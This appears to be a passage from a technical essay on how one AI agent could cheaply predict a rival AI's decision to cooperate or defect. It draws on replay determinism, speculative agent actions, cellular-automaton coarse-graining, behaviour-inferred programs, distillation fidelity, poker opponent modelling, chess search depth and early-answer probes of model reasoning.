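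An exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. In tests described in *EigenAI* (2026), two machines with H100 chips, the same software and fixed seeds produced identical results in all 10,000 runs. When one machine used the older A100 chip instead, the token scores differed by about one ten-millionth. That difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token is chosen when two scores are nearly tied. To be sure of an exact replay, A would therefore have to know B's seed, chip type, software version and number format. It would also have to know that B is still running the same model, because cloud providers sometimes replace a model with a new version under the same name without notice (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

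Even a perfect copy of B needs B's input. While reasoning, B may search the web, query its company's database or read notes from earlier negotiations. A's copy may get different search results, and it may have no access to the database or the notes. The copy could guess what these tools would return, but some results are impossible to guess. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of measurements from a training run, which an agent can learn only by doing the run. A must also run the copy in an isolated environment so that its actions have no outside effect, such as sending emails or placing orders in B's name.

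### Guessing while the rival is still thinking

A can guess B's action and start working on a response while B is still thinking, instead of waiting for a replay to finish. Chess programs have done this for decades, and chess programmers call it pondering. While the opponent considers its move, the program guesses the move and searches the resulting position. If the guess is right (a ponder hit), the program has a head start and can sometimes reply at once. If the guess is wrong, the program discards that search and starts again from the real position.

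Chess programs of similar design guess each other's moves correctly more often. In *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4*, on a computer-chess forum, IWB counted by hand the moves that a program called Fire guessed correctly. Fire guessed 53 of 99 moves in a game against Rybka 4, but only 37 of 93 against Stockfish, which was also very strong. Two games prove little, although IWB had seen the same pattern in thousands of others. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, replied that he would expect a program playing itself to guess about 85 percent of moves correctly. He based this figure on experiments in which a program kept its choice about 85 percent of the time when it searched one move deeper. He explained that equally strong programs with different designs often choose differently when several moves are about equally good. If the same holds for language models, A will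 find B easier to predict when both come from the same model family.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, applied the idea to language-model agents. Their design has a slow model, the actor, whose decisions count, and a fast one, the speculator, which guesses them. In a chess game between players P and Q, it works as follows:

1. P's actor starts thinking about its move.
2. Meanwhile, the speculator guesses up to three moves that P might make.
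3. Q starts working out a reply to each guess, all in parallel.
4. When P's move arrives, Q keeps the reply that matches it and discards the rest. If none matches, Q starts thinking as usual.

The guesses were most accurate when both roles used the same model with different prompts. The actor was OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and the speculator was GPT-5 at low effort. With three guesses per move, at least one was right 54.7 percent of the time, and games took 19.5 percent less time on average. For an online shop's customer service agent, the speculator correctly guessed 22 to 38 percent of the agent's requests to other software. For an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, three guesses included the right request up to 46 percent of the time.

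The time saved is smaller than the hit rate, and Ye and colleagues derive a formula for it. Let *p* be the probability that at least one guess is right, and let α and β be the average numbers of steps that the speculator and the actor can complete per second. If the times are random and independent, the share of time saved over a long task approaches

*p*/(1 + *p*) × α/(α + β).

Even a perfect and instant speculator (*p* = 1 and α far larger than β) cuts the total time only in half. After a correct guess, the next step is already under way, and this simple version doesn't guess again until that step ends, so it can speed up at most every other step. For *p* = 0.547, the formula gives a saving of at most 35 percent. The measured saving in chess was lower, partly because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought anyway.

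The extra guesses also use compute. With three different guesses per step and the chess hit rate, the paper's formula implies about 2.6 to 2.8 times as many tokens as playing without speculation. In the earlier example, A has one unit of compute for everything, so it would not have enough for this.

A speculator can also learn from experience. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a speculator a record of which actions tend to follow which, a store of similar past situations and a list of its own repeated mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 16.3 to 40.0 percent in a simulated household, where it had to guess what the environment would return. In customer service, where it had to guess the customer's response and then the agent's next action, accuracy rose only from 12.7 to 19.9 percent. When the team ran the system live on 300 Wikipedia questions, 40 percent of the guesses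 were right, but they saved only 892 of 19,024 seconds, or about 5 percent. The actor typically took 4.9 seconds per step and the speculator 1.7, so each correct guess saved only about 3 seconds.

Chen and colleagues built AOSPEC, which speculates about both an agent's actions and the results of its tools. They tested it on recorded runs of command-line agents, in which 17 percent of the tool calls took 97 percent of the tool time. A speculator that guessed only those calls correctly would have a hit rate of 17 percent but would hide nearly all of the waiting for tools, so AOSPEC concentrates on the slow calls. It cut total time by 11.8 percent when the agent's model wrote 50 tokens a second, and by 32.5 percent at 1,000 tokens a second, where tools account for more of the total.

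A speculator can gain more time by guessing several steps ahead, but errors compound because each guess builds on the ones before it. Chen and colleagues measured how often every action in a guessed chain was right. The last column below shows what the rate would be if every step had the same independent chance of success.

| Steps guessed in a row | All correct (measured) | All correct (if independent) |
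|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

The measured rates fall more slowly than they would if the guesses were independent, probably because some tasks are routine from start to finish, but a chain of five guesses was still almost never right.

A predictor that needs only one future action can skip the steps in between. Chen and colleagues had their speculator generate 32 candidates for a single later action. The candidates included the right action 23.7 percent of the time for the next step and 7.7 percent of the time for ten steps ahead. Predicting a single action is closer to A's problem, since A needs to know only whether B will cooperate or defect, not each step that leads there.

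None of these hit rates measures how often A would predict B correctly. Chen et al. and Li et al. count a guessed action as right only if every detail matches, including the file name or order number. B has only two options, so a random guess would be right half the time.

A wrong guess also does much more harm in a simultaneous game than in chess. In chess, Q never has to move before it sees P's move, so a wrong guess only wastes some compute. In a simultaneous game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, A has to act at the deadline without having seen B's action. If A cooperates because it wrongly guesses that B will, it gets 0 instead of 1 and cannot take its move back. A could prepare a response to each of B's two possible actions. That would save time if B had to move first, but in a simultaneous game A still wouldn't know which response to use.

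Ye and colleagues also built a system that does act on its guesses, adjusting an operating-system setting that affects how quickly a computer responds. The speculator changes the setting every second, and the actor overrides it every 10 to 15 seconds after a more careful analysis. In a 20-second test, the 95th-percentile response time was 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 with the actor alone. Acting early worked because the actor could correct each setting within seconds. In a negotiation, A could act early in the same way only if it could withdraw its cooperation after seeing what B did.

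### Agents in environments that do not wait

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the agent thinks. In 2025 and 2026, several teams built tests in which the environment keeps running, so an agent that thinks too long misses its chance to act.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. Each game step lasts as long as the agent needs to write a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as standing still or continuing in the same direction. One agent, built on the DeepSeek R1 reasoning model, planned at length before acting. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. It often carried out plans for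 a situation that no longer existed, such as turning the snake after it had moved on. A's replay of B can likewise go out of date if B receives a new message after the replay has started.

Cutting the reasoning off at the deadline did not help. When Wen and colleagues forced R1 to stop and answer, it scored 0.01, while a model that answered without long reasoning scored 0.39. R1 produced useful actions mostly when its reasoning finished in time. They had more success running two models side by side. One planned continuously, while the other read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each step ended. As the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, this pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. An agent like A could also keep a provisional prediction ready, so that it has something to act on if the deadline comes before its replay finishes.

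More recent models have the same difficulty. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 180 tasks in six types of video game, scoring progress from 0 to 100. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model built for quick choices, which took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model they tested averaged more than 16.62, so speed alone was not enough either.

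Training can teach an agent how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on two arcade games and measured how its reward changed when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. An agent trained in games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97 percent of its reward. An agent trained in games that kept running lost 18 percent on familiar tasks and 31 percent on a new one. The second agent's training gradually reduced the time available, and the agent received new observations while it was still reasoning. Even at the fastest speed, it did better than a version trained to answer without reasoning.

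No agent in these games had to predict another agent as capable as itself. The cooking partner, for instance, followed a script. The results still show what happens when an agent's reasoning takes longer than the time it has. The default action in the games was often harmless for a step or two, whereas a conditional cooperator has only one deadline and defects if it runs out of time.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-6.1-sol do its slow reasoning between games, so that Jev didn't have to wait for it during play. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev, which then played alone. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19. If A knows in advance who its rival will be, it can prepare in a similar way. Before the negotiation, it can run full replays of B on practice cases and use the results to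 build a predictor that is fast enough to use during the negotiation.

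## Models that leave out the rival's internal detail

A predictor that A prepares in advance helps only if it does less work than B. An abstraction-level model saves work by leaving out most of B's internal detail, and it predicts correctly if that detail doesn't affect whether B cooperates. Physicists have worked out the conditions under which internal detail doesn't affect the prediction in systems far simpler than an AI.

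### When a simpler description gives the same answer

The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computationally irreducible" for a process whose result can't be reached substantially faster than by running the process itself. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, admit that this definition is loose, because it is hard to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allowed that irreducible systems can have some "superficial reducibility", meaning that the computation can be shortened to a limited extent.

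If B's reasoning is irreducible, A can't learn all of it with much less work than B does. But A needs only one fact about the outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, whether a complex system can still be predictable to someone who wants only coarse information about it. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

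To coarse-grain an automaton, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single value. Let P be this simplification, F one step of the full system and G one step of a simpler system. The simpler system is a valid model if, for every starting row x,

P(Fᴺ(x)) = G(P(x)).

On the left, the full system runs for N steps and P then simplifies the result. On the right, P simplifies the starting row and the simple system runs for one step. If the two sides always agree, anyone who wants only the simplified result can discard the detail at the start and run only the simple system.

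Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example is rule 146, which produces a 1 from the patterns 111, 100 and 001 and a 0 from the other five. Its behaviour looks random. They grouped the cells in threes, writing 1 for a block of 111 and 0 for any other block. The simple system is then rule 128, which produces a 1 only from 111.

This works because rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only from five 1s one step earlier. Neighbouring patterns overlap by two cells, so 111 can be followed only by 111, which produces another 1, or 110, which produces a 0. The pattern 100 can be followed by 001, which also produces a 1, but the next pattern then begins with 01 and produces a 0. Three 1s in a row therefore require seven 1s two steps earlier and nine 1s three steps earlier. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were 111 at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

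The simple system has a third as many cells and takes a third as many steps, so it needs one ninth of the cell updates. Even those updates are unnecessary, because under rule 128 a run of 1s loses one cell at each end on every step, so a run of length L has shrunk to L − 2t after t steps. We can use this formula to predict exactly how long the solid stretches of 1s in rule 146 will last, but not the random-looking pattern around them.

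Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complex-looking ones. They did not know whether the other 16 were impossible to coarse-grain or just needed larger blocks. Finding a simplification can take a lot of computation, because there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to assign a 0 or 1 to every possible block of N cells. For N = 7 that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) wrote a search that abandons unpromising assignments early, and a laptop could then check every pair of elementary rules up to N = 7. The same 16 rules still had no known simplification. A model of a system that takes little compute to run may therefore take a great deal of compute to find.

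A simplification can also be useless. Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, and it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld counted as proven irreducible. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The reduction works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. They wrote 1 for a block of 01010 and 0 for every other block, so the simple model makes the correct but trivial prediction that no 01010 blocks will appear after the starting row. In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that some coarse description almost certainly exists for any automaton once the blocks are large enough, but it may not answer the question someone wants to ask.

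They also describe an automaton that is closer to A's problem. Each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who needs to predict only the digits can ignore the letters. The rival that works out the joint plan in detail but cooperates whatever it finds is like this automaton.

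Predicting whether B will cooperate can take a lot of computation, even though there are only two possible answers. Suppose B cooperates only if a long calculation ends in an even number. Any step of the calculation could change whether B cooperates. To save computation, A needs a simplified state that it can carry forward from the start of B's reasoning to the end, as the simple automaton does.

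The discarded detail may still greatly affect B. In rule 146, changing a cell inside a block can change the full pattern indefinitely without changing any simplified value. Similarly, B's choice of wording may affect every later sentence of its reasoning, and even the plan it proposes, without affecting whether it cooperates.

Israeli and Goldenfeld required their condition to hold exactly for every starting row. A can accept a model that is sometimes wrong, as long as A knows how often. Researchers have built and tested three kinds of low-compute models of an agent: short programs, smaller networks and short lists of strategies.

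### Short programs inferred from behaviour

Much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe a method called ROTE that represents such routines as Python programs. Its input is a record of what an agent saw and did, typically over 20 steps. It then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the record and writes a short program that might have produced the same actions. It does this until there are 30 candidate programs.
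2. Each program gets a starting weight, equal to the probability that the language model gave to the program's text.
3. ROTE runs each program on the recorded steps. It multiplies the program's weight by 1 − ε for every action the program gets right and by ε/(k − 1) for every one it gets wrong, where k is the number of possible actions and ε is a small allowance for noise.
4. The programs then vote on the agent's next action, in proportion to their weights.

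For example, with six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct action multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02, so each extra mistake makes the program 45 times less likely.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on scripted agents and people moving around a grid, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table compares ROTE with asking a language model directly what the agent will do next. Both columns show the best result from three small language models.

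| Behaviour to predict | Possible actions | Asking directly | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, about ten steps ahead | 6 | 34% | 52% |
| People, about ten steps ahead | 6 | 18% | 33% |
| Language-model agents, next action | 19 | 33% | 54% |

These rates are well above chance, but many predictions are still wrong. ROTE did best on repetitive behaviour, such as walking in an L shape. On behaviour with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner, human predictors did better. B's decision about a joint plan is closer to behaviour with a goal.

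One variant of ROTE shows that discarding the wrong detail can sharply reduce accuracy. In this variant, the language model first summarised the record in plain English and then wrote programs from the summary. With the language model that did best overall, this raised accuracy on the scripted agents from 48 to 52 percent but cut it from 54 to 16 percent in the simulated house. The house records listed rooms, furniture and objects, and the summaries left out details that the programs needed.

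The first prediction takes the most compute, because the programs have to be written first. Thirty programs of up to 2,000 tokens each come to at most 60,000 tokens, three times as many as B writes in the earlier replay example. But the language model that wrote them had only 16 billion parameters, so by the same rule of thumb the writing takes at most 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, about half of the 4 × 10¹⁵ for a replay of B. This estimate excludes reading the record and rewriting programs that fail. The 30 programs can also be written in parallel, so A would wait only as long as it takes to write about 2,000 tokens, instead of 20,000. Later predictions need almost no compute, because the computer only has to run the finished programs. Jha and colleagues also found that programs inferred in one grid predicted the same agent in a different grid better than the other methods did, though less well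 than in the original grid.

More capable language models can reconstruct more complicated programs. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, hid the code of 75 game-playing programs, the longest nearly 450 lines, and asked 12 language models to reconstruct it from the programs' behaviour. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 new games, could design up to five opponents to test the hidden program, and revised its reconstruction. The score measures how far the reconstruction's actions are from the real program's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In poker, a bet of 90 chips counts as much closer to a bet of 100 than a fold does.

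In their best rounds, the models removed 34 to 72 percent of the distance between a simple starting program and the real one. Each run cost $0.06 to $13. GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's own coding tool, reduced the average distance to 0.12 at low reasoning effort and 0.08 at high effort. Designing test opponents helped some models, mainly the stronger ones. Weaker models often designed opponents that did nothing and so revealed little.

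Programs that played better were no harder to reconstruct, which is encouraging for an AI that has to predict an equal. But all 75 programs were fixed, and Rahmani and colleagues point out that they did not adapt, hide their strategy or react to being tested. B could do all of these. Imperfect reconstructions were still useful. When a language model wrote a program to beat the hidden one, its program won more often if the model had the reconstruction than if it had only the rules of the game, and most often if it had the real source code.

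### Smaller networks trained to imitate the rival

A could instead train a small network to copy B. In knowledge distillation, a large network (the teacher) produces outputs for many inputs, and training adjusts a smaller network (the student) until its output probabilities are close to the teacher's. A's practice replays of B can supply the training examples. The speculators described earlier also predict an agent using little compute, but many of them are ordinary models with no special training on that agent.

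Developers usually judge a student by how well it performs, but A needs to know how often it makes the same decision as B. Suppose B and the student each cooperate in 90 of 100 negotiations. If they defect in the same ten, the student predicts B correctly every time. If none of their defections coincide, the student is wrong about B in 20 negotiations. In ten of those, the student cooperates while B defects, so A would be exploited.

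Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured this kind of agreement, which they call fidelity, in networks that classify images. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, a student trained on many examples agreed with its teacher more than 99 percent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, one student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 77 percent of new images. The highest agreement any student reached on this task was 86 percent, with a group of five networks as the teacher.

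The students were large enough to match their teachers, but training did not produce the right weights. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. In one test, the student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100 percent when the student's starting weights were a mixture made up of at least 37.5 percent the teacher's final weights. A could use B's weights in this way, but only if the student had the same architecture as B, and the student would then take as much compute to run as B.

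Some of the agreement between students and their teacher did not come from imitation. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because good classifiers tend to give the same correct answers. Whether to cooperate with A has no such correct answer, so a student's high rate of agreement with B on factual questions could overstate how well it predicts B's decision.

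Language models show the same gap between performance and agreement. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. On two sets of simple arithmetic word problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89.1 percent of the time on one set and 94.5 percent on the other. A 1.5-billion-parameter student needs about a ninth of that teacher's compute per token.

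Students that performed better did not agree more with their teachers. On two of the six maths datasets, the students that agreed more scored lower, and the other four showed no significant relationship. Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher, and found that students could do well without following their teacher's steps. Such a student may match B on familiar negotiations for different reasons, and then act differently from B on an unfamiliar one.

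Models trained to imitate agents can also predict them less accurately than inferred programs do. In the simulated house, Jha and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the agents, and it was significantly less accurate than ROTE at predicting their next actions.

### Opponents reduced to a few strategies

Poker programs have used an even simpler model of an opponent, a short list of ways it might play the rest of the game. A chess program can search a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. The same method does not work in poker, because the players' cards are hidden and the value of a position depends on how the opponent plays from there.

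*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Every move has an average payoff of zero against an opponent who always plays this mixture, so a program that assumes such an opponent would rate all three moves equally. It might always play rock, and a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

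They solved this by letting the simulated opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. Before play, their poker program, Modicum, computed a rough strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified version of the whole game. For searches in the second betting round, the opponent could follow the blueprint or one of three variants that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding variant, for example, they multiplied the blueprint's probability of folding by ten and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. For the first round they used ten strategies, generating most of them by repeatedly finding a good reply to Modicum's current play and adding it to the list.

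A short list of strategies can cover many kinds of opponent, because the simulated opponent chooses from the list separately in each situation it can tell apart. With ten strategies and 100 such situations, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The table shows Modicum's results against two earlier champion programs, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
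|---|---|---|
| No search during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one opponent strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several opponent strategies | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Modicum's blueprint took 700 core hours (equivalent to one processor core running for 700 hours), compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. In a separate test on a smaller form of poker, searching to the end of the game would have meant solving a problem about 10,000 times larger than the one the program's search solved. When the search used only one opponent strategy, it left the program easier to exploit than a simple rounding method did, but with 16 strategies it came close to the best result that Brown and colleagues thought achievable in that test.

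Brown and Sandholm (2019) extended the method to six players in Pluribus, which beat elite professionals. Each simulated player had four strategies for the rest of the hand. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the blueprint took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and Pluribus ran on two processors during play. Pluribus also saved compute by treating similar hands as identical. This can erase small differences that matter, so during play Pluribus did it only when reasoning about later betting rounds and kept full detail for the current round.

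Both programs looked for play that would work against any strategy the opponent might choose. They didn't try to predict what a particular opponent would do, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those for ROTE or distillation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this approach leads A to defect, because defecting guarantees at least 1 whatever B does. To cooperate conditionally, A would instead have to find out which strategy on the list B is following.

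Suppose the list contains three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and cooperate only with a conditional cooperator. Before the negotiation, A could run B once against a program that always defects and once against a conditional cooperator. B would cooperate in both tests under the first strategy, in neither under the second, and only against the conditional cooperator under the third. Two full runs would therefore identify B's strategy, but only if it is on the list. A strategy such as "cooperate unless the stakes are very high" could produce the same results as the third one.

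### What a model costs per encounter

Most of a model's cost comes before its first use, so it matters how often A will meet B or copies of it. Let F be the one-off cost of building the model, v the cost of each prediction with it, and r the cost of a full replay. Over n encounters, the model costs F/n + v per encounter. It is cheaper than replaying B every time if

n > F/(r − v).

In the earlier example, a replay of 20,000 tokens cost $1. Suppose A infers a program from 100 runs of B and pays $13 for the inference, matching the number of games each model saw in RevengeBench and the highest inference price there. The program costs $113 to build and almost nothing to run, so it becomes cheaper than replays after 113 encounters. Training an imitator on 10,000 runs of B would cost at least $10,000. If each of its predictions costs a ninth as much as a replay, the imitator becomes cheaper than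 replays only after about 11,000 encounters.

If A has no time for a replay during the negotiation, a model built beforehand may be worth building even for a single important negotiation, although it takes far more compute in total than one replay would. But A has to check the model again, and perhaps rebuild it, whenever B's developer updates B.

The model is also most likely to be untested in important negotiations. If one negotiation in 1,000 has very high stakes, 10,000 ordinary examples include only about ten of them. A model could be wrong about all ten and still be 99.9 percent accurate overall. Getting all ten right would be only weak evidence that the model is reliable, since a model with a 25 percent error rate on such cases would do so about 6 percent of the time.

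One error of this kind can lose A more than all its correct predictions gain. Suppose A has 999 ordinary negotiations with the payoffs in the original table, and one in which every payoff is 2,000 times larger. In each ordinary negotiation, mutual cooperation earns A 2 points more than mutual defection would, for a total gain of 1,998. If A then cooperates in the large one because it wrongly predicts that B will too, it gets 0 instead of the 2,000 it would have got by defecting.

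B may also behave differently when the stakes are high. It has reason to think for longer, so a simple rule that fitted its routine decisions may no longer predict what it does. It could cooperate in small negotiations to earn trust and then defect in a large one. Rahmani and colleagues note that their scores cover only the situations that came up in the games, and that rare situations may matter disproportionately.

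If A has B's weights, it can write realistic high-stakes negotiations, run B on them in full, and add the results to the simplified model's training and test data, rather than wait for these rare cases to come up. It can also use the simplified model only for routine negotiations and run B in full when the stakes are high, if there is time.

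## Running only part of the rival's computation

If A doesn't have time to run all of B's computation, it can run part of it and stop. This partial simulation keeps all of B's internal detail for the part that A runs, whereas an abstraction-level model does not. A then has to assume that the rest of the computation would not have changed B's choice. Researchers have measured how often that assumption fails for chess programs, which search to increasing depths, and for language models, which reason in text. If B is also simulating A, A must also cut off the chain of nested simulations, which would otherwise never end.

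### Stopping a search at a lower depth

A chess program usually searches one ply ahead (one move by one player), then two, then three, and so on. It has a preferred move after each search, so a predictor that stops it early still gets an answer. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine. If each one triples the work, skipping the last search saves about two thirds of the total.

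In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran Hyatt's chess program Crafty to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often its best move changed. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with another program, DarkThought, on 343 positions. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, the programs still found a new best move in about 16 percent of searches. This fits Hyatt's estimate that a program picks the same move about 85 percent of the time when it searches one ply deeper. Between 30 and 50 percent of the new moves had not been the program's best move at any lower depth.

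The next table covers the 106 test positions from the openings of real games. It gives the share in which the preferred move differed from the one at the previous depth.

| Depth in plies | DarkThought | Crafty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 31.1% |
| 9 | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| 11 | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| 12 | 17.9% | 22.6% |
| 13 | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| 14 | 13.2% | 19.8% |

Suppose DarkThought is the rival and always searches to 14 plies. A predictor that stops at 13 needs a third of the computation and predicts the right move in 87 percent of the 106 positions. Stopping at 12 takes a ninth of the computation. DarkThought changed its move 31 times over the last two depths, so the prediction is right in at least 75 positions, or 71 percent. Stopping at 10 takes about 1 percent of the computation, but the prediction is then guaranteed to be right in only 34 percent of positions. The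 true share is probably higher, because some positions changed more than once and some changes reversed earlier ones.

Many changes come from near-ties, in which the top rank alternates among several good moves with almost equal scores. At depth 11, 11 of DarkThought's 20 changes went back to the move it had preferred at depth 9. A predictor can tell from the scores when the choice is close. It can also keep a list of every move that has ranked first so far. At depth 14, DarkThought's final choice was already on that list in 101 of the 106 positions. Such a list would help a predictor that can prepare several replies, but A has to commit to one action.

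Heinz found no clear sign that changes of best move would die out beyond 14 plies. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty on 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies, and on other positions to 20. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game. Sample size probably explains the disagreement. For a measured rate of 16 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with Heinz's 343 positions, which is enough to hide a slow decline, and about 1 point with 4,500.

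These programs are decades old. Modern ones search much deeper and skip more unpromising moves, so the exact rates may not carry over. The rates also overstate the difficulty of A's problem. A chess program chooses among about thirty legal moves, and a switch between equally good moves counts as a change. If B searches through versions of the joint plan, a deeper search may change which version it prefers without changing whether it cooperates. A shallow search is most likely to mislead A when B's decision depends on something that only a deep search finds, such as a way to exploit A several steps into the plan.

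### Stopping a language model's reasoning early

If B is a language model, A can stop its copy of B after any sentence of reasoning and make it answer, a method called forced answering. A adds the marker that ends B's reasoning, followed by the beginning of an answer, such as "My decision is to". It then reads the probabilities that B gives to "cooperate" and "defect" as the next word. If A has B's weights, it can instead use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from B's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process text. A has to train the probe on finished runs of B, but after that each prediction takes almost no compute.

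In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced five models to give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. They tested one model at two levels of reasoning effort, making six set-ups in total. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest average among these set-ups.

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
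| Choosing a tool from a list | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 |

Many of the changes lasted only a sentence or two. When Datta and colleagues counted only those that lasted several sentences, the averages for maths fell to between 1.1 and 2.7. A should therefore rely on B's forced answer only after it has stayed the same for several sentences.

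In nearly all the tool-choice cases, the models gave the same answer before reasoning as after it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes a similar result in two models. Before a model had written any reasoning, simple probes of its activations predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether it would call a tool. Shifting the activations towards or away from a tool call also influenced the decision, which suggests that the early signal helps cause it.

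If B's choice were settled this early, A would need to process only B's input. For a brief of 5,000 tokens and the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, that takes about 10¹⁵ operations and little time. Writing out B's reasoning would take another 4 × 10¹⁵ operations and more than three minutes.

Other actions are much harder to predict. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined an agent that chose among four moves at each step, so a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. A probe predicted the next move with 41.5 percent accuracy before the agent reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards. For sequences of five moves, the best probe was right only 7.3 percent of the time. Deciding whether to cooperate is like choosing a tool, because B picks from a short, fixed list. But if B first has to calculate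 the joint plan's value, it may decide as late as it would settle on the answer to a maths problem.

#### When the answer settles

Models often reach their answer suddenly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence in its answer after each sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The paper calls the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached this boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

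The reasoning after the boundary influenced the answer much less than the reasoning before it, although the later reasoning often contained phrases that sounded like doubt or checking. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20 percent of the numbers in the text before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share of the numbers after it.

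Researchers disagree about whether the point at which a model commits to an answer depends more on the model or on the task. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Probes could predict its answer almost from the start on general-knowledge questions, but on graduate-level science questions their accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where early commitment is most likely.

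Boppana and colleagues also tested how much reasoning a predictor can skip. They stopped R1 when a probe's confidence reached a set threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved 50 percent of the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

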